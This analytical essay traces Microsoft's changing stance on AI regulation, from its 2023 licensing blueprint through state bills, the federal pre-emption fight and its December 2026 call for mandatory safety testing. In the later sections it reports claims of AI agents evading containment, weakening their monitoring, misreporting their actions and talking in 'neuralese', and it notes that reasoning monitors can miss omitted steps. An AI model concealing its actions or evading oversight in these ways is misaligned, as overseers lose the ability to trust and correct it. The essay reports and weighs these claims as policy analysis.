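| Outside check before release | External experts help test the model | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor |
| Release | Licence | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
| Data centres | Licence | No licence |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks, and reports of large training runs | Identity checks, with records for the state on request |
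| Shutdown | For AI that controls critical infrastructure | For any covered model, whatever its use |
| Penalties | Not specified | Up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, then up to 30% |

From 2028, the bill would have barred anyone from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. None of the other four bills came as close to requiring permission before release. The committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was accurate because no official would have approved individual models. The certificate would have been weaker than Microsoft's licence in one respect, because auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit.

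In August, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, one of several amendments Anthropic had made a condition of its support. They also replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that was not a condition of release. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* describes the August version, which required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance.

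The bill's customer checks closely followed Microsoft's idea. The operator of a computing cluster would record the identity, purpose and internet addresses of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. Unlike the federal draft rule of January 2024, the bill covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

The fine-tuning rules were the weakest part technically. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy of its model unless someone had retrained the copy with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee so much. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures showing that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, someone could begin to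 change the model with one 65-millionth of the amount of text used to train it.

That worried developers of open-weight models most, since anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so a company could still publish its weights. But it would still have been responsible for safeguards that other people could remove.

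### What Microsoft said about SB 1047

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters, and it treats all three as opponents of the bill, but it quotes only Meta's and Google's objections. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* says that Microsoft did not formally oppose the bill, though it said it would prefer a national law.

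The official record favours Obsolete's account. The committee's June list of registered opponents includes many trade associations but not Microsoft, and puts BSA under "oppose unless amended". Microsoft could have hardened its position during the two months of debate that followed. Its partner OpenAI openly opposed the bill in August, arguing that AI rules should come from Congress to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws (Fortune, 2024).

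In a letter asking for a veto, a coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) attacked provisions that resembled Microsoft's. It called the customer checks "industry-killing" and objected to "kill switches". The letter is not evidence that Microsoft had changed its mind about customer checks.

The bill's whistleblower protections were also relevant to Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. According to The Markup, the technology companies said little about these protections in their letters.

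Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Microsoft had made much the same point about applications, but the objection applies equally to its proposed licence for highly capable models.

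### The labelling bill

Microsoft supported AB 3211, a California bill by Assembly member Buffy Wicks that would have required watermarks in the metadata of photos, videos and audio that AI had made or significantly changed. Large social media platforms would have had to show users a label they could understand. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe all sent letters of support, and that TechCrunch saw Microsoft's letter.

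The bill fits the blueprint's "know your content" duty, although it would have placed much of the work on the makers of AI tools and on social platforms, whereas Microsoft had placed the duty first on whoever deployed the AI. The bill would also have burdened Microsoft relatively little, because the company had promised in 2023 to mark images from its own products.

BSA, Microsoft's trade association, had written to California earlier in 2024 that the bill was "unworkable", partly because it gave companies too little time to give notice when a watermark failed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. The letter did not reflect Microsoft's own position, though BSA and Microsoft may have been judging different versions of the text.

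The state Senate did not vote on AB 3211 before the session ended on 31 August. In September, California enacted a separate labelling law, SB 942. It requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Legislators later postponed its start to August 2026.

### Three laws without permission before release

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The attorney general can seek penalties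 of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 dropped the customer checks, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but kept whistleblower protections.

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

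Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Of the three laws, SB 315 is closest to the blueprint because it requires outside checks on a company's work.

All three would let a developer release a dangerous model before any official had approved it. In the earlier example, a model could help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. SB 53 requires its developer to have published its rules for such a case, and the developer could face a penalty for breaking them. But if the rules let executives approve the release, SB 53 gives California no power to stop it.

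It is unclear whether Microsoft supported or opposed any of these three laws. The company generally prefers national rules, but a supporter of a single federal law may still accept a mild state law, or prefer it to a stricter one.

### The ten-year moratorium

While New York was considering the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the clause would probably have displaced.

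Congress has often replaced state rules with national ones, as it did for food labels in 1990. Obsolete pointed out that the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter of the moratorium, had told a conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing".

The moratorium was in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most others need 60 votes. Senate rules limit budget bills to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new federal broadband funding. A state that took any of the new money but kept regulating AI could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund. According to the Institute for Law & AI, senators later cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions, including one for general laws that do not single out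 AI.

Despite the changes, the Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, Perrigo and Chow (2025) reported in Time. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced the amendment. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians against unauthorised AI imitations.

### Microsoft's part in the campaign

The main evidence that Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium is a Financial Times report of 18 June 2025. It cited people who said that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* relays the report and identifies one of the lobbyists as Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association to which all four companies belonged. None of the four companies would comment to the Financial Times, according to AppleInsider.

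This is good evidence that INCOMPAS, an association to which Microsoft belonged, lobbied for the ban, but weaker evidence of what Microsoft told it to ask for. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) found that companies had largely left the fight to trade associations, which makes it hard to tell what any one member wanted.

Microsoft also made its own, narrower request. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". In a fuller statement, quoted in The Guardian's *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, he said Microsoft supported "federal preemption on frontier models and their security and safety" but wanted to leave room for states in areas where they had "traditionally exercised authority".

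The moratorium went much further. It would have covered state laws on AI-generated sexual images, automated phone scams and software that sets rents, none of which concerns the safety of frontier models. It also fit poorly with the blueprint, which had left most applications to existing law, because much of the US law against fraud and discrimination is state law. The exception for general laws would have protected some of it, but states could not have added AI-specific rules to fill gaps.

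In the original headline of its article, the Guardian reported Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, as saying that Trump's ban would "hold us back", which would have put him at odds with his employer's reported lobbying. The newspaper corrected this on 24 June. Horvitz had said that regulation could speed up progress if governments did it properly, and had not criticised the moratorium by name.

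At the Senate hearing in May, Smith had offered measured support for "giving the country time", which he compared with the light regulation of the early internet (Fortune, 2025). He also wanted the federal government to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". A review before release would be a federal safeguard, although he did not say whether it would be mandatory.

Other companies pushed harder than Microsoft for pre-emption. Obsolete reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google asked for it in their advice on Trump's AI Action Plan in early 2025, while Microsoft's submission did not mention it. A political consultant working against the moratorium told Obsolete that Microsoft's lobbying was "pretty tame" compared with that of Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft is also absent from a Politico list, quoted by Lawfare, of companies seeking national rules to restrain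 the states.

Microsoft reported spending roughly $10 million a year on federal lobbying from 2021 to 2024. Like its EU spending, the total covers many subjects besides AI. In federal disclosures, companies list the subjects and often the bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each. We also can't reliably identify Microsoft's spending on a California or New York bill in a federal total. A rise or fall in the total therefore could not show whether the company had worked harder for pre-emption.

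### The executive order and the proposals of 2026

PYMNTS's *AI Giants Push to Block State Rules* reports that technology companies kept pressing the White House and Congress for pre-emption after the Senate vote. In late 2025 Republicans tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later.

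The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' purchase and use of AI. It did not exempt frontier safety laws such as SB 53. It is unclear whether Microsoft supported the order.

Just Security criticised the White House's proposal because it borrowed terms such as "undue burden", which have no settled meaning in federal pre-emption law. Companies and states could spend years in court finding out which state laws survived. In the meantime, a developer might not know whether it had to report an incident to California.

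The White House also pressured individual states. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes the White House's use of "carrots and sticks" and gives the example of a Tennessee bill on large frontier models and companion chatbots, sponsored by Ken Yager, a Republican.

In June 2026 a draft federal bill proposed a shorter ban, which would displace state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This was closer to what Humphries had supported, because it concerned how companies develop AI and would leave states more freedom over its uses. It would probably have suspended much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Senate talks on AI safety legislation stalled that September, and by November New York was registering developers for the RAISE Act.

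### Can Microsoft want regulation and oppose state laws?

Asking for one federal regulator is consistent with opposing fifty state ones. Microsoft addressed the blueprint mainly to the federal government, and in September 2023 Smith told a Senate subcommittee of "the critical role legislation must play". A frontier developer also trains one model and sells it in every state, so it cannot easily make a separate version for a single state such as Illinois.

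Historical precedent partly supports Microsoft's narrower request. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area, and that differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify pre-emption. It also usually required a national market in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. Frontier models meet that condition better than products such as tenant-screening software. Carnegie argued that the best time to act was after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before state regulation had become entrenched.

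By that standard, Humphries spoke too early. The fifty conflicting approaches were still a forecast in June 2025, when no state had a law like SB 53 in force. The laws that followed differ but hardly conflict. A developer can meet both California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit by reporting to both states within 72 hours, or sooner if a shorter emergency deadline applies. When Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for state laws with incompatible requirements, one pointed to 57 different definitions of AI. Those definitions may raise a company's legal costs, but it can usually comply with all of them by following the broadest.

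Microsoft had earlier welcomed state rules on a technology that no federal law covered. In 2020, Fortune recalled, Smith praised the country's first facial recognition rules, in Microsoft's home state of Washington, as a "significant breakthrough". Microsoft could fairly answer that facial recognition is an application and that the company's 2025 statement still left room for states, but this does not explain why frontier models, which Microsoft considered more in need of new rules than most applications, should have had no state rules while Congress did nothing.

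The charge of inconsistency is strongest on timing. Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty for large models in January 2025, and Congress had not replaced it. A ten-year ban would have kept all three state laws from operating without setting Congress a deadline to write its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a moratorium without a federal plan "the worst of both worlds". The ban would have meant relying on developers' self-restraint, an approach Microsoft had rejected in 2023.

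Wiener accused companies in general of telling states to leave regulation to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act. The accusation fits Microsoft less well, because the company had supported a federal licensing proposal in 2023. But its June 2025 statement, as printed in The Guardian, supported pre-emption without making a federal safety law a condition. The Senate was then considering the moratorium, so the statement helped the case for a much broader measure than the one Microsoft described.

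That remains Microsoft's clearest statement on pre-emption. On 8 December 2026, Smith asked Congress to give a federal agency legal authority over AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the inconsistency would disappear if Congress created the agency and displaced the state laws at the same time, but if it displaced them first, developers would again be subject to neither the state laws nor a federal agency.

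## Microsoft's return to mandatory rules in 2026

In February 2026 Smith told the India AI Impact Summit that AI companies did not need legislation to behave responsibly on matters such as child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). In December he wrote that AI companies could not regulate themselves while competing for customers, and asked Congress to let the government stop the release of dangerous models. The two positions are compatible because the February remark concerned other subjects, but by the end of the year Smith put much more weight on competition between companies than on their good intentions.

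### July: regulation without a rulebook

By the summer the Trump administration was using export controls to regulate AI. It had made abrupt moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). Export law allows sudden action because the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to export a product, without first publishing a rule.

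In July Smith complained to Fortune of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He added that businesses could not plan without rules.

This complaint was about the form of regulation and gave Microsoft a commercial reason to want a statute. If Congress wrote the rules, companies could know in advance which models needed review and what the government could do about them.

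### September: a code for Microsoft's models and a promise to Trump

In mid-September, Microsoft AI, the division Mustafa Suleyman runs, published a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. The draft forbids the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. It runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code's stated aim is to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person.

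The draft addresses a gap in Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which since February had covered loss of control without setting a level of risk at which Microsoft would delay a release. But developers can implement such a code only through training and testing, and the ban on hidden reasoning is particularly hard to check. Monitors often read the steps a model writes down before it answers, so they may not detect a step the model leaves out.

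Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development at the time. Suleyman told Fortune that the leading laboratories should now coordinate on safety, and that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). In 2025 Microsoft had opposed sending EU authorities its forecasts of a model's abilities during training. Suleyman was now asking companies to share more than they had to, though he did not necessarily have regulators or unfinished models in mind.

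Executives of six leading AI companies accepted voluntary safety standards at the White House in September at Trump's urging, BNN Bloomberg reported. He described the standards as "morally binding". The Korean article *마이크로소프트 사장 “AI가 통제 벗어나”…2027년 상반기 내 출시 중단 법안 통과 촉구* (송, 2026) cites a Guardian report that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman were among those who signed.

It is unclear whether Microsoft was one of the six. If it was, Smith declared the arrangement insufficient less than three months after his own company joined it. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft but no longer speaks for it, dismissed the president's plan to rely on industry self-regulation as crazy, according to 송.

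### October: milk, washing machines and an emergency brake

Smith told the BBC in October, "Your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI." He wanted global safety rules, with Britain taking the lead (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He also said that milk faces more safety rules than AI, and called for incident reports and an emergency brake for developers (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also urged an emergency brake (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*).

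The comparison with milk leaves out the main difficulty, which is that nobody can yet write a similarly precise rule for a frontier model. Dairies can follow a rule such as heating milk to 72°C for at least 15 seconds because scientists know which bacteria the heat kills. AI was also more regulated in October 2026 than the comparison suggests. The EU could already fine developers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 had been in force since January.

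The word "brake" had also acquired a wider meaning. In 2023 Microsoft used it for a way to disengage AI that controlled critical infrastructure. An emergency brake for developers could mean a switch that shuts down any AI system, which needs good engineering, or a way to stop a company's work on one, which someone must have the authority to order.

On 13 October, Smith said that industry and governments had to "act with urgency" to create "real and effective safety standards", according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026). He set out Microsoft's proposal for such standards eight weeks later.

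### "AI safety can't wait"

At the start of December, before Microsoft returned to supporting mandatory rules, Suleyman told Axios, "If we can't align it we should not build it," according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning a model means making it reliably follow human intentions.

Smith published "AI safety can't wait" on Microsoft's official blog on 8 December. He also gave a speech in Washington that day and appeared on CNBC. He asked Congress to pass a law with support from both parties in the first half of 2027. The plan has five points, which appear in a Chinese wire report, 新浪网's *微软呼吁美国国会2027年上半年通过全面AI安全立法 建议对最危险AI能力的开发和使用设定法律限制* (2026):

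1. Put legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities.
2. Regulate the safety of the most advanced models, and have the government evaluate them.
3. Require cloud providers to verify who is using AI models.
4. Make society better able to cope with AI incidents.
5. Strengthen international cooperation.

Microsoft wants to put two kinds of AI off-limits, according to Raw Story's *Microsoft sends shivers online with 'insane' AI admission* (2026). One is AI that keeps building more powerful AI without meaningful human oversight. The other is tools for breaking encryption, the mathematical scrambling that protects bank accounts, power grids and most other digital services.

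Smith suggested that the government consider restricting private companies from possessing models that could attack encryption, according to Prokerala's *Dangerous AI systems should not be left in private hands* (2026). This is stricter than anything in the 2023 blueprint, which would have let a licensed company keep and run any model that met the conditions.

A restriction on possession would be hard to define. During the weekend before Smith's post, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, Song reports. A law that covered only AI designed to break encryption might miss a general model that turned out to be good at it, while one that covered every model with the ability might forbid the tests that found these weaknesses. Congress would probably need an exception for approved security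 research.

A ban on such models would also not stop people from using a method that one of them had already found. Someone who had read the method could write software to use it, without any AI. So companies also have to replace the weak encryption, as Microsoft and other technology companies had urged in a joint statement days earlier.

Smith also raised the possibility of moving some of the riskiest AI research to government laboratories, according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026). The idea sounds broader in the Guardian's account, as 송 relays it, which says that only governments and national laboratories might conduct the most advanced research, as with nuclear research. Whether the idea covers "some of the riskiest" research or "the most advanced" could determine whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's main work would stay in private hands.

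The history of nuclear power shows what such a change would involve. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material under government ownership, and Congress did not open nuclear power to private companies until 1954. The government could take ownership because it had built the industry during the war. Private companies built frontier AI, so the government would have to acquire computing power, hire or compensate the people who work on it, and prevent anyone from taking copies of the models.

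Microsoft wants a government agency to evaluate the most advanced models before release. The agency would have "explicit legal authority" to halt or delay a release it considered too dangerous, and it could demand safety improvements before the public got the model. Its tests would add to the company's own safeguards, independent evaluation and oversight by the company's board, 송 reports.

In his speech, Smith compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He also urged the government to hire more people with expertise in AI safety, BNN Bloomberg reported. When Microsoft opposed compulsory outside assessment in Brussels in 2025, it argued that few outsiders could do the work. Hiring evaluators would address that shortage better than making the tests optional.

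Cloud providers would have to verify the identity of customers who asked for large amounts of computing power or high-risk AI capabilities, and watch for signs of misuse. Microsoft compares this with the stricter duties that banks took on after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is the blueprint's "know your customer" duty, except that Smith now clearly makes the cloud provider responsible for it. The checks would apply to a criminal who rented computers from Microsoft or a competitor, but not to someone running a downloaded model at home.

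Companies would have to report some serious AI incidents, and government and industry would respond to them together. Countries would cooperate on safety standards and customer checks.

### A power to halt compared with a licence

Under Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal, a company would have to wait for the regulator's approval before going ahead. The 2026 proposal would give the regulator only a power to halt, so a company could go ahead if the regulator did nothing.

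The FDA uses both arrangements. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but it may generally begin testing one on people 30 days after filing an application, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". Smith's comparison with drug approval suggests a licence, while the power to "halt and delay" that he mentions resembles a clinical hold.

The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If an agency has 40 evaluators and each model takes eight of them six weeks, it can examine about 43 models a year. If developers submit 60, 17 will go unexamined that year. With a licence, those 17 stay off the market until the agency examines them. With a 30-day limit and a power to halt, they go on sale without a completed evaluation, unless the agency halts models it has not examined.

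Microsoft also wants evaluation to be compulsory, which brings its plan closer to a licence. If the law forbade release until the agency had finished its tests, a slow agency could block a model without ever making a decision, but if the law set a deadline for the tests, the model could be released once the deadline passed. Congress's choice of deadline would therefore determine whether the proposal amounted to a licence.

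The two arrangements also put the burden of proof on different parties. An applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas an agency that halts a release normally has to justify its order, possibly in court. In the earlier example, experts could reasonably disagree about whether refusing 99 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack is good enough. That disagreement would favour the regulator under a licensing system and the developer under a power to halt releases.

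Both would go further than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill, which would not let the government block a model because of its test results.

Smith's July complaint could apply to his own December proposal. Microsoft wants the agency to stop models it considers "too dangerous", but companies cannot plan around that phrase unless the law or the agency explains it. According to Raw Story, Smith praised the Trump administration for informally pressing laboratories to delay releases or do more testing, but said this would not be enough. A statute would improve on informal pressure by specifying the source of the government's power, but it would give companies clear rules only if it also set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

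Smith's choice of an agency in the executive branch also carries the risk that a president might press it to stop a competitor's model or release a favoured company's. The senators' 2023 framework, which Smith supported, called for an independent oversight body. The FDA is part of the executive branch too, but it has detailed legal standards and procedures for approving drugs, which a new AI agency would start without.

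### The proposals of 2023 and 2026 side by side

| | May 2023 | October to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A few highly capable models, and AI that controls critical infrastructure | The most advanced models, and the most dangerous capabilities |
| Regulator | A new agency | An executive-branch agency, comparable to the FDA |
| Permission before release | Licence | Government evaluation, with a power to halt or delay release |
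| Capabilities off-limits | None listed | AI for breaking encryption, and AI that builds stronger AI without meaningful oversight |
| Data centres | Licence for the operator | Some of the riskiest research might move to government laboratories |
| Customer checks | By the company dealing with the customer, or the cloud operator | By the cloud provider |
| Brakes | On AI that controls critical infrastructure | An emergency brake for developers |
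| Incident reports | To the regulator, by the licensed developer | Compulsory for some serious incidents |
| Open-weight models | Left open | ABC News reports no specific rule |
| Timetable | None | A law in the first half of 2027 |

The 2026 plan is stricter about particular dangers. In 2023 Microsoft described a process by which a company could get almost any model approved. The 2026 plan lists kinds of AI that private companies perhaps should not have at all.

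Microsoft's 2026 position is less demanding than the blueprint about what companies must do before they release a model. The blueprint called for advance notice of a training run and checkpoints along the way, so the regulator would have known about a dangerous model months before its release. A power over releases applies only when the developer wants to sell the model or give it away, and by then the company may have been using it internally for some time.

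ABC News' account of the plan doesn't include a licence for data centres either. Customer checks could replace part of that licence by helping to identify people who rent computers for dangerous projects, but they do not protect a model from theft.

Open-weight models remain the hardest to regulate. A power to halt could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights but, like a licence, it would not bind a developer abroad. If that developer published the weights, enforcing a law against possessing the model would depend on finding copies on private machines. Smith's interest in international cooperation therefore makes sense, though countries would have to agree on more than common tests.

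### Microsoft's reasons for acting now

In November 2023 Smith did not think AI posed an immediate threat to humanity's existence, although he wanted governments to move faster on safety brakes (Deschamps, 2023, *AI won’t pose immediate existential threat but ‘safety brakes’ needed*). In December 2026 he wrote that people's loss of control over AI had gone from a theoretical danger to "a practical problem", but his evidence for this is uneven.

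Smith cited "multiple failures in AI containment at frontier research labs", agents acting against real targets, and AI systems that concealed or misreported their actions to avoid monitoring. Developers themselves had already reported agents that weakened their monitoring and broke into outside systems, which supports this part of his case. Smith also wrote that the labs were struggling to align their more powerful systems with human intentions.

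But failures inside laboratories only indirectly support a power to block releases. If a model escapes a test environment before anyone has decided to sell it, a ban on selling it comes too late. These failures are a better argument for rules on development, such as Microsoft's limit on AI that builds stronger AI, or for the notice and checkpoints the company proposed in 2023.

The claim that attracted the most attention has much less support. Smith wrote that agents were beginning to seek out other agents unexpectedly and communicate with them in "neuralese", a language people do not understand. He names no system, laboratory or date in the passage Raw Story quotes.

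Researchers generally use "neuralese" for information that a model passes on as internal numbers instead of words. Agents from different companies normally exchange text, because a model can make little use of another's internal numbers without special training or connections between them. Agents might develop a shorthand that people find hard to read, but it would still be text that investigators could record. Without an example, we can't tell which of these Smith meant, or whether the agents were in an experiment or in ordinary use.

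Smith's argument about cyberattacks is better supported, though it too goes beyond the evidence in places. He described a "dramatic surge in cyberattacks" and wrote that agents gave lone attackers abilities that only nation-states had two years earlier. Google had reported in November that attackers were exploiting more software flaws and using AI models to do it quickly, according to 송. ABC News reported that a month of cyberattacks and outages had disrupted government agencies, banks, travel and communications, but it linked only some of them to AI agents. It described an attack on Canadian government networks as "suspected" to involve AI. These reports don't show that one person with an AI agent can now do everything a national intelligence service could do in 2024.

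Smith also attributed the outages to software repairs. Some organisations could not keep up with them, and the pressure to install them quickly left less time for testing, so the repairs themselves caused failures. This is one of the better arguments for a power to delay a model's release. If a new model finds thousands of flaws, a few extra weeks could give software companies time to repair them properly. The delay would help only if someone used the model to find the flaws in the meantime, and if no competitor released a similar model first.

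The warning about encryption had the strongest official support. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, and had urged companies to upgrade at once. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move to stronger encryption years from now, but reportedly brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, the same period in which Smith wants Congress to act.

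Smith warned that the danger could spread to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as AI improved in fields beyond mathematics and programming. Progress in mathematics does not show how soon AI will make it easier to create a pathogen, because that takes materials and laboratory skills, whereas a computer can quickly check a proof or a program. But a regulator would be unwise to wait for a successful attack before testing whether AI can help someone carry one out.

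Smith's last reason was that the industry "will not save itself". He wrote that industry leaders often said in private that nothing would happen until after a catastrophe. A company that delays a model may lose customers to competitors that do not. ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed advanced models in recent months over safety concerns. These delays show that companies sometimes hold models back despite competition, but they also fit Smith's argument, because neither company could make the others wait.

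### Reactions and the plan from Anthropic

Much of the early reaction was to Smith's tone and his remark about neuralese. Raw Story reported that the AI commentator Andrew Curran called it "an unusually strong statement" and that one X user replied "INSANE". These responses show surprise that a senior Microsoft executive would write such things, but they are little evidence of whether the proposals would work.

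Dario Amodei had proposed legislation in November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Like Smith, he wanted compulsory tests by people outside the company. He went further than Smith on development, proposing evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Smith would prohibit AI that builds stronger AI without meaningful oversight, but Amodei's waiting period is easier to enforce because it gives a number of days. Smith's evidence about containment failures also supports Amodei's plan better than it supports a power over releases. Amodei opposed a general pause in AI development.

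David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Microsoft's licensing proposal drew the same accusation in 2023, and parts of the December plan are open to it too. Mandatory customer checks would again favour large cloud companies. If the government moved research into its own laboratories, it would need a great deal of computing power, which Microsoft sells.

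Other parts would cost Microsoft money. Microsoft could not sell a halted OpenAI model, and its own models would have to pass the same tests. The evaluations would probably affect OpenAI and Anthropic first, since their unreleased models had found the encryption weaknesses. The law would threaten small companies less if it covered only models at that level, but Microsoft's call for evaluation of the "most advanced" models does not define where that level begins.

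Sacks's objection also matters in practice, because a president who shares it could veto the law or appoint an agency head who never halts anything. In September 2026, three years after publishing their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their bill. Smith gave Congress less than seven months to pass a law that goes further than theirs.
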